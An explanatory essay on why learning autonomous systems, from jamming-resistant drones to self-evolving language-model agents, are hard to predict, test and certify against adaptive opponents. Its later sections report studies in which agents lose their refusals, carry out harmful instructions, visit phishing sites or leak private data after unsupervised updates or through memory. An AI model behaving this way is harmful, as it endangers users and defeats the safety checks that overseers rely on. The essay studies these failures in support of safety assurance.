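# Predictability of learning autonomous systems in adversarial environments

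## What it means to predict a system that learns and acts on its own

The predictability of an autonomous system is how well people can tell in advance what it will do and what will result. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a self-driving car or a drone that plans its own route. Regulators care about predictability before they license the car, and commanders care about it before they send out the drone. Prediction gets harder when the system keeps learning after its release, and harder still when an adversary studies it and changes tactics in response.

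### A drone and a jammer

In a simple example, a small surveillance drone sends video to its operator over one of four radio channels, choosing a channel every second. An opponent's jammer, a transmitter that can drown out one channel at a time, also chooses every second. If both choose the same channel, the operator loses that second of video. The drone keeps a score for each channel, raises it when the video gets through, lowers it when the video fails, and favours the channels with high scores. The jammer counts how often the drone has used each channel and favours the ones used most.

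The example is simple but realistic. The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a study of the service's research priorities for the following two decades, called for radios that change frequency to resist jamming and for smarter jamming to defeat the countermeasures in enemy radars. It also noted that frequency agility had been difficult to certify even when engineers built it in software.

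The *state* of the contest is everything about the drone and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the drone's position and battery, the scores in its memory, the jammer's tally, and the weather. The *history* is the full record of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state or after each history, such as "pick the channel with the highest score" or "roll a four-sided die". The drone cannot see the jammer's tally, so its policy must use the history. If *h* is the history, the policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *h*) of picking each channel *a*.

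*Learning during use* means changing parameters, memory or strategy from experience after deployment. The drone's scores are about the simplest case. A *frozen system* has parameters and memory that no longer change once it is in service, though many frozen systems were produced by learning. For example, the program that recognises vehicles in the drone's video may have learned from a million photographs at the factory and learn nothing more in the air. The difference matters for certification because, as *Autonomous Systems and Safety* (Winfield, 2017) points out, current methods of safety assurance assume that the system being certified will never change.

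The rule that updates the drone's scores may itself be fixed, in which case a single unchanging policy maps every possible history to a pick. Anyone who knew that rule and the whole history to come could work out what the drone would do, but the opponent supplies half of that history.

A machine does not have to be very intelligent to count as autonomous. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, which is a matter of degree and distinct from intelligence. Engineers disagree about where autonomy begins. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, class an assembly-line robot as merely automated, because the factory controls its conditions so strictly that engineers can predict everything it does. The International Committee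 of the Red Cross (ICRC) sees no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems and calls both autonomous. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines an autonomous system as any machine that senses, processes what it senses and acts on the result without further human intervention. The assembly-line robot is the more useful example for understanding prediction, because it shows that much of the difficulty comes from a machine's environment.

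Some parts of the environment are fixed, at least for the length of a mission. A hill that blocks channel 2 today will block it tomorrow. Others, such as weather and civilian radio traffic, change on their own and can ruin a channel at any hour, whether or not the drone is flying. The jammer is an *adaptive opponent*, which deliberately chooses its actions in response to what the drone has done, because every second of video the operator loses is a gain for the other side. (Game theorists call a contest with exactly opposed interests a *zero-sum game*.) Leahy and colleagues also mention systems that alter their own environment. For instance, the drone's transmissions might push nearby civilian radios on to other channels, and those radios would be reacting to the drone without trying to harm it. Last year's records are a fair guide to next year's weather but a poorer guide to jamming, because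 the opponent was responding to last year's drone and would have responded differently to one with different habits.

Surroundings are also why engineers separate verification from validation. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its written requirements, while *validation* is checking that the system and its requirements suit the real task and conditions. Suppose the drone is required to leave a jammed channel within one second. It does so in every trial and passes verification. In the field, the opponent notices that the drone always moves to the next channel on its list, and starts jamming that one instead. The drone still meets its requirement but would fail validation, because the jamming leaves the operator unable to see anything.

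### Sequences, frequencies and bounds

Someone who asks whether the drone is predictable may want any of several kinds of prediction. A *sequence forecast* gives the exact order of actions and reactions, such as channel 3, jammed, channel 1, clear. A *frequency forecast* gives how often each kind of outcome will occur, such as the share of video that gets through. A *bound* states that, under stated assumptions, some outcome will never occur or will never exceed a given rate. Safety requirements often take this form. Leahy and colleagues give two examples from driving: a car must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees, and its accident rate must be below one per million hours in daylight on major highways.

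Instead of learning, a drone could choose its channel each second by rolling a fair four-sided die, while the jammer learns as well as it can. Nobody, including the drone's designers, can forecast the sequence of picks. But whichever channel the jammer chooses, the drone picks it with probability 1/4, so the operator should expect to lose about 25 seconds of video in a 100-second flight. In about 95 flights out of 100, the loss will be between 17 and 33 seconds. This frequency forecast holds against every possible jammer, provided that the die is fair and the jammer cannot see the roll before it transmits.

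The forecast allows for a flight in which the jammer hits every second, though the chance of that is only 1 in 4<sup>100</sup>. A bound, by contrast, rules some outcomes out. Suppose the drone has a timer that turns it for home after ten seconds without a working link. As long as the timer works, the drone will never continue its mission for more than ten seconds while out of contact. This bound holds whatever the jammer does, but we can't use it to predict how often the timer will go off.

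If the drone uses its scores again instead of the die, it will do much better against a jammer stuck on one channel, which is the reason for letting it learn. Against a jammer that has worked out its habits, it may do much worse. The figure of 25 seconds no longer holds, and no other figure can replace it until someone specifies which jammer the drone will face. The bound from the timer is unchanged. By letting the drone learn, the designers therefore lose only their frequency forecast, since they could not forecast the sequence with the die either.

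Chess is a familiar example of the same separation. A spectator can be almost certain that a champion will beat a novice without knowing which moves the champion will play. A spectator who could predict every move could play as well as the champion. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes a remark about this "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes, and makes a similar argument about machines more intelligent than any human. If a person could accurately predict such a machine's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the premise. The argument is sound, but it only rules out predicting the complete sequence of decisions. A novice can still foresee many of a champion's individual moves, such as forced recaptures, and the argument doesn't rule out predicting how often a system will act in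 a certain way or what bounds its behavior will stay within.

Knowing that a system will fail without knowing when also has legal consequences. Spazian and colleagues describe a "known unknowns" paradox about responsibility for autonomous weapons. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. But all autonomous systems fail, which may itself be grounds for anticipating harm, even without knowing when or how it will occur. A commander in that position has something like a rough frequency forecast but no sequence forecast, and the legal question is whether that counts as foresight.

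### Predictability, understandability and reliability

People can correctly predict what a system will do without knowing why it does it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between the demand that military AI do what people expect (predictability) and the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). The "black box" of the title is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal process they can't.

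Understandability and predictability can occur separately. The die-rolling drone's program is easy to understand, but nobody can predict its next channel. A frozen image-recognition program may be opaque to the people who built it and still return the same label for the same photograph every time. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that opacity nonetheless entrenches a degree of unpredictability, because nobody can ever be completely confident in how an opaque system will behave. That seems right about complete confidence, but opacity only rules out forecasts based on the system's mechanism. People can also extrapolate from past behaviour, which works even for an opaque system as long as the system and its surroundings stay the same. When a learning system faces an opponent, both change, so opacity limits prediction much more there than it does for a frozen program on a quiet production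 line.

According to Spazian and colleagues, who summarise the 2020 report among others, predictability and understandability are not static or universally measurable, and they depend on the environment and on the users' capacity to understand the system. Bayesian surprise, the formal measure in *Unpredictability of AI*, also depends on the observer. It compares what an observer believed before seeing the behaviour with what the observer believes afterwards, so two observers with different knowledge of the drone's scoring rule will get different values from the same flight.

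The ICRC distinguishes reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, which it defines in two senses. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, and in the broad sense it is knowing the outcome of activating the system in a particular circumstance. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel landmine, which may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it. Such a mine is highly reliable and, in the narrow sense, highly predictable, but whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering weapons that circle until they detect a certain type of radar signal and then dive at the source. The user knows what will trigger the attack but not where it will happen or whether civilians will be nearby.

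A machine that often breaks down can still be quite predictable, since failure can itself be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) observes. Conversely, AI systems can be hard to anticipate even when they are functioning as designed, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls the "predictability problem". A drone that learns a bad habit has not malfunctioned, because its scores rose and fell as the engineers intended. A reliability test that looks for breakdowns would find none.

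### The Air Force's claim about near-infinite states

In May 2010, after a nine-month study, US Air Force chief scientist Werner Dahm delivered *Technology Horizons*, a report that explained why autonomous systems are hard to approve. Its main theme was that the Air Force should use far more autonomy in nearly everything it did, to save manpower and to act faster than adversaries limited to human planning speeds. Dahm saw trust as the obstacle. Methods for building much more autonomous machines already existed, but the Air Force had no way to establish that they were fit for use.

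High levels of adaptability produce what the U.S. Air Force called "near-infinite state systems". Such a system could face so many input states that testers can try at most "an insignificantly small fraction of them". With the methods available at the time, nobody could verify such a system, so nobody could certify it for anything beyond comparatively trivial applications. Only systems with relatively low levels of autonomy would pass the approval rules. Adversaries without such rules might field far more autonomous weapons and gain an advantage, so the study recommended research into new methods of verification and validation.

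The premise about testing is hard to dispute, but the step from there to "unverifiable" is weaker, because a system with a vast number of possible inputs can still be verified. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2<sup>128</sup> inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly a trillionth. Engineers still routinely prove such circuits correct, because the rules of addition cover every input at once. The drone has no equivalent of those rules. Nobody has written down exactly what counts as correct behaviour in every situation, and nobody has a trustworthy description of what the jammer might do. These gaps explain more of the difficulty than the number of states does, and the argument based on that number omits them.

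The study also does not distinguish between bounds and frequencies. A tiny sample cannot show that something never happens, but it can give a good estimate of how often it happens, however many possibilities there are, if the sample resembles the conditions of use. The size of the state space does not determine whether tests of a learning system can resemble its use against an opponent who reacts to it. The study treats the adversary mainly as a rival who skips certification, and hardly considers that the adversary's reactions might make a test result out of date.

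Dahm's covering letter warned that overcoming this barrier might take a decade or more, while the body of the study called it reasonable to expect reliable methods within the next decade. Sixteen years later, there is still no reliable general method. Leahy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that autonomous systems still meet too wide a variety of situations for exhaustive testing to be the primary means of verifying them, though they see room for proofs about some systems and about simplified models of others. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) reports that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the behaviour of modern machine-learning models. Exhaustive testing is often impossible for deterministic software too, as the adding circuit shows, although the paper contrasts such software with machine-learning models as though it could be tested under every condition.

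The Air Force's argument also leaves the size of the problem vague. A set of states is either finite or infinite, and "near-infinite" doesn't distinguish a finite set small enough to test from one far too large. The term also conflates the states inside the machine, such as the drone's scores, with the inputs that reach it from outside. For a contest with a known number of moves on each side, we can count the possible courses of events.

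## How the number of possible action and reaction sequences grows

If a system has *a* options in each round and its opponent has *b*, one round can go *ab* ways. Each of these can continue in *ab* ways, so there are (*ab*)<sup>2</sup> possible sequences after two rounds and (*ab*)<sup>*T*</sup> after *T* rounds.

With five options on each side, ten rounds give 25<sup>10</sup> possible sequences, or about 9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. A computer that simulated a million sequences per second would need about three years to cover them all. Twenty rounds give about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> sequences, which would take the same computer about 290 trillion years, or some 20,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware helps very little, since a computer a thousand times faster could cover only about two more rounds in the same three years.

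The drone and the jammer each choose one of four channels every second, so there are 16 possible combinations per second and 16<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>, possible sequences in a 100-second flight. This count excludes the weather, the terrain and everything else that might differ between flights.

Engineers use the term *state-space explosion* for a related problem, in which the number of states multiplies with every part added to a system. If each of *n* parts has *k* settings, the system has *k<sup>n</sup>* states, so 34 on-off switches have about 17 billion. Hoffman (2009) argued in *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems* that state-space explosion makes exhaustive tests of advanced aircraft software infeasible and unaffordable, a year before *Technology Horizons* made a similar argument. The number of sequences multiplies with each round instead,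 so even a system with very few states can have very many sequences. A light switch has two states, but someone who decides every second whether to flip it can produce any of 2<sup>100</sup> different sequences in 100 seconds.

### Merging histories into states

Testers can often avoid most of this work. If the system is frozen and deterministic, so that it always does the same thing after the same history, only the opponent's choices branch. Ten rounds then give 5<sup>10</sup> cases, about ten million, which the computer can simulate in ten seconds. The number still grows exponentially, though, and at twenty rounds it is back to 9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, which again takes the computer three years.

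Testers can avoid far more trials when many histories leave the system in the same state. Suppose the system can be in any of 1,000 states, and its state and the opponent's latest reaction together determine what it does and which state it enters next. Testers can put it in each state, try each of the five reactions, and record what happens. After 5,000 trials they have a complete table of its behaviour. A contest of any length follows entries in this table, so they can look up how the system would respond to any series of reactions. They may still have to search the table for dangerous sequences, as engineers do in model checking, but they don't have to run the system again.

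| What testers must cover, with five options on each side | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 9.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Every series of reactions to a frozen, deterministic system | 9.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Every pair of state and reaction, with 1,000 states | 5,000 | 5,000 |

This works only if the testers know what the states are and can put the system into each of them. If the system's responses are partly random, the testers also have to repeat each trial often enough to estimate the probability of each response.

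In board games, merging move sequences that lead to the same position greatly reduces the number of cases. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) gives 26,830 sequences of moves for tic-tac-toe but only 765 positions. Both figures also merge rotated and mirrored boards. The paper estimates roughly 10<sup>123</sup> sequences and 10<sup>47</sup> positions for chess, and roughly 10<sup>360</sup> sequences for Go. A chess program that looks only at the current position can ignore the order of earlier moves, which reduces the number of cases by a factor of about 10<sup>76</sup>. The remaining 10<sup>47</sup> positions are still far too many to test.

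Language models are a more extreme case. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a frozen model's probabilities for the next token depend only on the tokens in its context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that such a model is equivalent to a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a window of *K* tokens, the chain has about *V<sup>K</sup>* states. They calculated that the chain for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 10<sup>9632</sup> possible transitions between states, while GPT-3 was trained on 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens.

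Most of those states are gibberish, though an opponent can still type them. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts at about *Vb*<sup>*K*−1</sup>, where *b* is the much smaller number of tokens that can sensibly follow any given one. This number still grows exponentially with the length of the window. If *b* were only 10, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would allow more than 10<sup>2047</sup> meaningful contexts.

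### How learning and hidden information undo the merging

When a system learns during use, its memory becomes part of its state. Suppose the system with 1,000 states also remembers the opponent's last ten reactions and uses them in its choices. Each of the 1,000 states then has 5<sup>10</sup> versions, and the number of pairs rises from 5,000 to about 49 billion. If the system remembers every reaction, two different histories never lead to the same state.

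How much this growth hinders testers depends on what the system retains from its experience. Each second, the drone uses one of four channels and the video either gets through or fails, so 100 seconds allow 8<sup>100</sup> different histories, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. If the drone's scores depend only on how many times each channel has worked and failed, order doesn't matter, and the histories reduce to about 26 billion sets of tallies. A computer checking a million sets per second would finish in about seven hours. But it makes sense for a drone facing a jammer to give recent seconds more weight, since the jammer's behavior may have changed. Order then matters, and almost no two histories produce exactly the same scores.

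Hidden information can make behavior hard to predict even when there are few states. Two drones can be in the same place with the same battery level and still choose different channels because their scores differ. Testers who can't see the scores may think they have covered a situation when they have tested only one version of it. Similarly, the drone can't see the jammer's tally, so the jammer may react differently in situations that look identical to the drone.

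In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) gives an example with only two states, one good and one bad. The learner sees the same uninformative signal at every step until the last, when it finds out which state it has reached. With *A* actions and *m* steps, it needs on the order of *A*<sup>*m*−1</sup> attempts to learn the right actions. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the early actions in such problems to the dials of a combination lock, which gives no sign of whether the first digits are right.

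The difficulty arises even in deterministic environments. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) considers those in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and only at the final step. In the worst case, a learner has to try about half of all the sequences. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, that is about 4.9 million sequences.

A tester looking for the one series of reactions that makes a system fail has the same problem if there are no signs of the failure along the way. Real systems usually do show signs. For example, a radio link often weakens before it breaks, and a tester can follow the weakening. The lock is therefore a worst case rather than a typical one, although a failure that depends on the contents of a hidden memory can be almost as hard to find.

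### Counting policies

A policy covers every contest the system might face, not just the one that a single sequence describes. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* (2020) defines a deterministic policy as a rule that gives one action for each state at each time step. With *S* states and *H* steps, the rule has *SH* entries, and each entry can be any of *A* actions, so there are *A<sup>SH</sup>* such policies. Two actions, two states and two steps give 16 policies. Five actions, 1,000 states and ten steps give 5<sup>10,000</sup>, a number with almost 7,000 digits.

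There are even more policies that use the whole history. Over ten rounds, with five possible actions and five possible reactions in each, a deterministic system may have to act after any of 1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5<sup>9</sup> = 2,441,406 different histories. There are 5<sup>2,441,406</sup> ways to assign an action to every history, a number with about 1.7 million digits.

The number of policies matters when someone has to approve a system before it has finished learning, because the approval has to cover whichever policy the system ends up with. The policies don't have to be tested one at a time, since many of them differ only in states that never come up. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting point, each policy produces a single series of *H* actions, so the *A<sup>SH</sup>* policies can produce at most *A<sup>H</sup>* different series.

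A trial that shows what happens after an action in some state also provides evidence about every policy that takes that action there. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) uses this shared evidence in an algorithm that explores an environment before it is given a goal. The number of trial episodes the algorithm needs grows as *S*<sup>2</sup>*A*/*ε*<sup>2</sup> times a polynomial in *H*, ignoring logarithmic factors. From those episodes, it can compute a policy within *ε* of the best for any goal specified later.

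*Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2022) studies environments in which the average reward and the probabilities of what happens next are linear functions of *d* known features of each state and action. Its algorithm never needs more than about *d*<sup>2</sup>*H*<sup>6</sup>/*ε*<sup>2</sup> episodes, even if the number of states is infinite. Both guarantees require the environment to follow the same rules in every episode. A jammer that changes its tactics between flights violates this requirement, though the weather might roughly meet it.

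### Testing combinations instead of sequences

Software engineers cope with these numbers by using a *covering array*, a list of tests in which every combination of a few settings appears at least once. With three on-off switches, four tests cover all four joint settings of any two switches. One test has all the switches off, and each of the other three has a different pair switched on.

The saving grows with the size of the system, because each test covers many combinations at once. A single test of 34 switches includes 5,984 groups of three. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, whereas covering every combination for all 34 takes 17 billion. In general, the number of tests is proportional to *v<sup>t</sup>*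 log *n* for *n* factors with *v* values each, where *t* is the number of factors that the tests combine. Adding factors therefore adds few tests, while raising *t* by one multiplies the number of tests by about *v*.

In the ten-round contest, the method treats each of the opponent's reactions as a factor with five possible values. Covering every combination of values for any three reactions takes at least 125 tests, compared with about ten million to cover every possible series of ten reactions.

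Whether that is enough depends on how many factors have to coincide before something goes wrong. In software failure records collected by NIST, a single factor was enough to trigger 66% of the failures in medical devices, 29% of those in a web browser and 17% of those in network security software. One or two factors accounted for 97%, 76% and 62% respectively. Across six studies of different kinds of software, the maximum number of factors involved in a failure ranged from four to six, and NIST says it has never seen a failure that needed more than six.

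Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because programs decide what to do at branching statements, such as "if the pressure is below 10", and most of these depend on only a few variables. Among 7,685 such statements in avionics software, 74% contained one variable and 99% contained four or fewer.

For failures that depend on order, engineers use *sequence-covering arrays*, in which every ordering of any *t* events appears in at least one test, with or without other events in between. Ten devices can be connected in 3,628,800 orders, but NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* shows that 14 tests cover every order of any three. The justification is again empirical, since the failures in the reports NIST reviewed usually depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another. Each event occurs exactly once per test in these arrays, whereas a jammer can return to the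 same channel any number of times. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses extensions that also measure how well a series of tests covers combinations of input values in different orders.

These findings come from conventional software. There is less reason to expect them to hold for a neural network, because a network has few branching statements to inspect and usually mixes all of its inputs together. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. They blurred or otherwise degraded the images, and added typing errors or made other changes to the questions. Each of 1,500 questions had 40 variants with one kind of change and 400 with both.

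Wan and Wang then took two models in Alibaba's Qwen family and looked at the questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 single-change variants. When changes were combined, the models failed on fewer than 0.6% of the variants of those questions, but the failures were spread so widely that 26–29% of the questions had at least one. A covering array of 25 tests that included every pair of factors found only 53–57% of these vulnerable questions. When Wan and Wang ordered the tests by what had made other models fail, 25 tests found about 80%.

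The models were frozen, and nobody was trying to make them fail. Picking a joint variant at random would cause an error less than once in 160 attempts, but someone who knew which variant to use for each question could make the model fail on more than a quarter of the questions.

This difference is also why an opponent weakens the case for covering arrays. Suppose a system fails only when seven factors each take a particular value. If each factor has five equally likely values and varies independently, the system fails on average once in 5<sup>7</sup>, or 78,125, trials. An opponent who discovers the combination and controls the factors can cause the failure every time. Kuhn and colleagues also expect the failures that remain after testing and use to involve more factors, because engineers find and fix the simpler ones first. The failures left for an opponent to find in a well-tested system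 would therefore mostly be complicated.

However, attackers evidently do not need combinations of many factors to do damage in ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues also looked at 3,045 reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a program unavailable. A single factor was enough to trigger 93% of them, and practically all the rest needed only two or three. But attackers have little reason to search for complicated vulnerabilities while simple ones are available, so we can't tell from these records how many complicated ones exist. NIST calls tests of all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

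### Why a huge number of sequences does not prevent prediction

A contest with around 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences of actions and reactions may still be predictable. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, which can be arranged in far more ways than there are games of Go, yet its pressure is steady. This is because pressure is an average over a vast number of collisions, nearly all the arrangements give almost the same average, and no process in the gas favours the exceptions.

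The drone that chooses its channel by rolling a die has the same 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences as the drone that learns, yet its operator can forecast how often it will use each channel, whatever the jammer does. The learning drone must therefore be harder to forecast for some reason other than the number of sequences.

Averages can be stable for machine-learning models too. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) altered the inputs of image and text classifiers in several ways at once. From tests with one or two changes, they predicted average accuracy under three or four changes with an error below 7%. Because some changes interact, they trained a second model to predict the combined effect. If the changes had acted independently, they could have multiplied the separate accuracies, so 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would give about 50% under all three.

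Zekri and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, even a language model that keeps extending its own text eventually visits its *V<sup>K</sup>* states with fixed frequencies, whatever the prompt was. This may take a very long time. In a toy model they trained with two tokens and a window of three, the frequencies settled after about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness, but at a low level they had not settled after a million. The result doesn't apply if an opponent keeps adding text of its own.

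A contest needs more than a large number of possible sequences to be unpredictable, and what else it needs depends on the kind of prediction. A forecast of the sequence can succeed despite an enormous number of possibilities if both sides follow known deterministic rules from a known starting point, because a computer only has to follow the one sequence that will happen. The forecast fails if some of the choices are random or hidden, or if tiny errors in the estimated starting point grow quickly, as they can when two learners respond to each other.

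A frequency forecast fails if outcomes differ a great deal between sequences and the sequences that occur in use differ from those in the tests. Learning can cause this mismatch by changing the system's responses, and opponents can cause it by steering the contest towards sequences that go badly for the system. A bound requires an argument that covers every sequence, like the one for the drone's ten-second timer. Without such an argument, one untested sequence could break the bound, and a large number of sequences makes it impossible to test them all.

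Testers who can't try everything have to generalise from what they have tried, and for this they need a model of what drives the system's behaviour. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the U.S. Institute for Defense Analyses, contrasts aircraft with systems whose decisions nobody understands. Engineers know enough aerodynamics to test an aircraft near the limits of its flight envelope and infer that it is safe within them. The report then describes an imaginary self-driving car trained where the ground usually rises at the edge of the road. The car learns to look for the rise and seems to detect road edges perfectly, until it comes to a cliff and drives off. A single test beside a drop would have revealed the mistake, which a thousand more tests on roads with rising edges would have missed.

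## How learning during use changes the system that was tested

A system that learns during use can learn a new mistake after its last test, whereas the imaginary car that drove off a cliff had learned its mistake before anyone tested it.

### The learning loop

Learning during use works as a loop. The system acts, its surroundings respond, and the system stores the response as training data or as an entry in its memory. Its next action then comes from a slightly different system. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one turn of the loop as

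θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

where θ is everything in the system that can change, τ is the record of what it did and observed during a task, *r* is the feedback, and *f* is the update rule. For the drone, θ is the four channel scores, τ is the channel it used, *r* is whether the video got through, and *f* is the scoring rule.

The drone's data depend on its own earlier actions. Each second, it chooses one of four channels using scores built up over all the previous seconds, so it learns nothing about the other three. The feedback also depends on how the jammer reacts. A chance difference in a single second can therefore lead two identical drones to collect different data from then on and learn to behave differently.

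Much of machine-learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) call this assumption fundamentally untrue of the physical world in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*. At any time, a robot sees only a small part of what it will encounter over its lifetime. When its data change, it must determine whether the cause is sensor noise, its own actions, other agents or a lasting change in the environment.

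A car that learns how much room to leave shows how far the loop can carry a system. The car estimates the gap that other drivers accept when they merge, and leaves the same gap when it merges itself. After each encounter, it combines its estimate *g*(*t*) with the gap it has just observed, *x*(*t*):

*g*(*t* + 1) = 0.9 *g*(*t*) + 0.1 *x*(*t*)

Suppose the estimate starts at 20 metres and other drivers always leave 19. The estimate drops to 19.9 metres, then to 19.81, and levels off at 19. Now suppose the car meets rivals who watch the gap it leaves and always leave 1 metre less. Then *x*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) − 1, and the rule becomes

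*g*(*t* + 1) = 0.9 *g*(*t*) + 0.1 (*g*(*t*) − 1) = *g*(*t*) − 0.1

The estimate now falls by 0.1 metre at every encounter and does not level off. After 100 encounters it is 10 metres, half its value when the testers approved the car.

The first update is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it which kind of driver the car had met. An alarm for any update larger than half a metre would never go off, and a test that compared each version with the previous one would show almost no difference. Testers could see the drift only by comparing the current version with the original. Slower learning only delays the drift. If each observation had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same drop would take 1,000 encounters.

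### Parameter updates and lost skills

Shao and colleagues studied language models that keep updating their *weights*, the parameters that set how strongly one unit of a neural network affects another, without supervision. They used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. They tested two models on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps over 200 training steps. Both models' responses gradually became less safe, and the team notes that this happens even when the self-made training data contain nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The models were training on their own exercises rather than serving users, so the experiment shows that unsupervised updates can erode safety but does not measure how often this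 happens in deployed systems.

New training can also erase old skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* says this was first observed in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and persists in large language models. It happens because a network stores different skills in the same weights. For example, a model might have a single weight *w* that must be 2 for one job and 5 for another. Training on the second job alone moves *w* to 5, and the model can no longer do the first.

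IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies for forgetting into replaying old data, adding capacity for new skills, and regularisation, which limits how far important weights can move. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and the old skill works best at *w* = 2 and the new one at *w* = 5. Regularisation then minimises (*w* − 5)<sup>2</sup> + λ(*w* − 2)<sup>2</sup>, where λ sets how strongly the old value counts. The best *w* is (5 + 2λ)/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 gives 3.5, which suits neither skill. Large networks have more room for compromise. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, mainly slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills.

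A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is also a skill, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that it is stored in the same weights as everything else. Shao and colleagues saw safe behaviour of this kind lost in SEAgent, a program that operates a computer and trains on tasks it generates from its recent failures. Before this training, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. Testers who checked only whether it had become better at using a computer would have missed the change.

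### Exploration

A learner often has to try an action to find out whether it works. If the drone picks a random channel 5% of the time, it will do so in about five seconds of a 100-second flight, and it loses one second of video with each bad pick. Exploration can have far worse consequences for a physical machine. Roy and colleagues warn that exploring some parts of the world may carry an extremely high penalty, often without the learner knowing. A car that tries smaller gaps may collide before it has learned that they are too small.

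Too little exploration is also a problem. Suppose the jammer blocks channel 2, one of the drone's four channels, for the first few seconds of a flight. A drone that always picks its highest-scoring channel may then avoid channel 2 for a long time, and while it does, it can't discover that the channel is clear.

### Stored memory

A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour if it has a memory. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tests agents in which the language model is frozen and only a store of past experiences adapts.

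*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a store affects safety when nobody is attacking it. In a first test on an Enron employee's mailbox, an email assistant with memory accumulated violations, such as leaks of private information, over time. An assistant without memory did too, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To separate this effect from that of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the assistant with each copy on the same 40 messages, without letting the tests add to the memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant without memory had answered the same message safely and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory.

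In simulated medical and university offices, the rate of such violations rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that search widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only recent ones. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the team built the stress test from messages that had already caused violations in a pilot run. On a random sample, the rates were lower but also rose. The rise mostly persisted when the team shuffled the order of the past interactions, so for some designs, testers may be able to test the effect of how much a memory holds without testing every order in which it could have filled up.

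Summaries can introduce errors that were not in the original records. In one example, an assistant condensed two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can move an agent's stored knowledge further and further from the facts.

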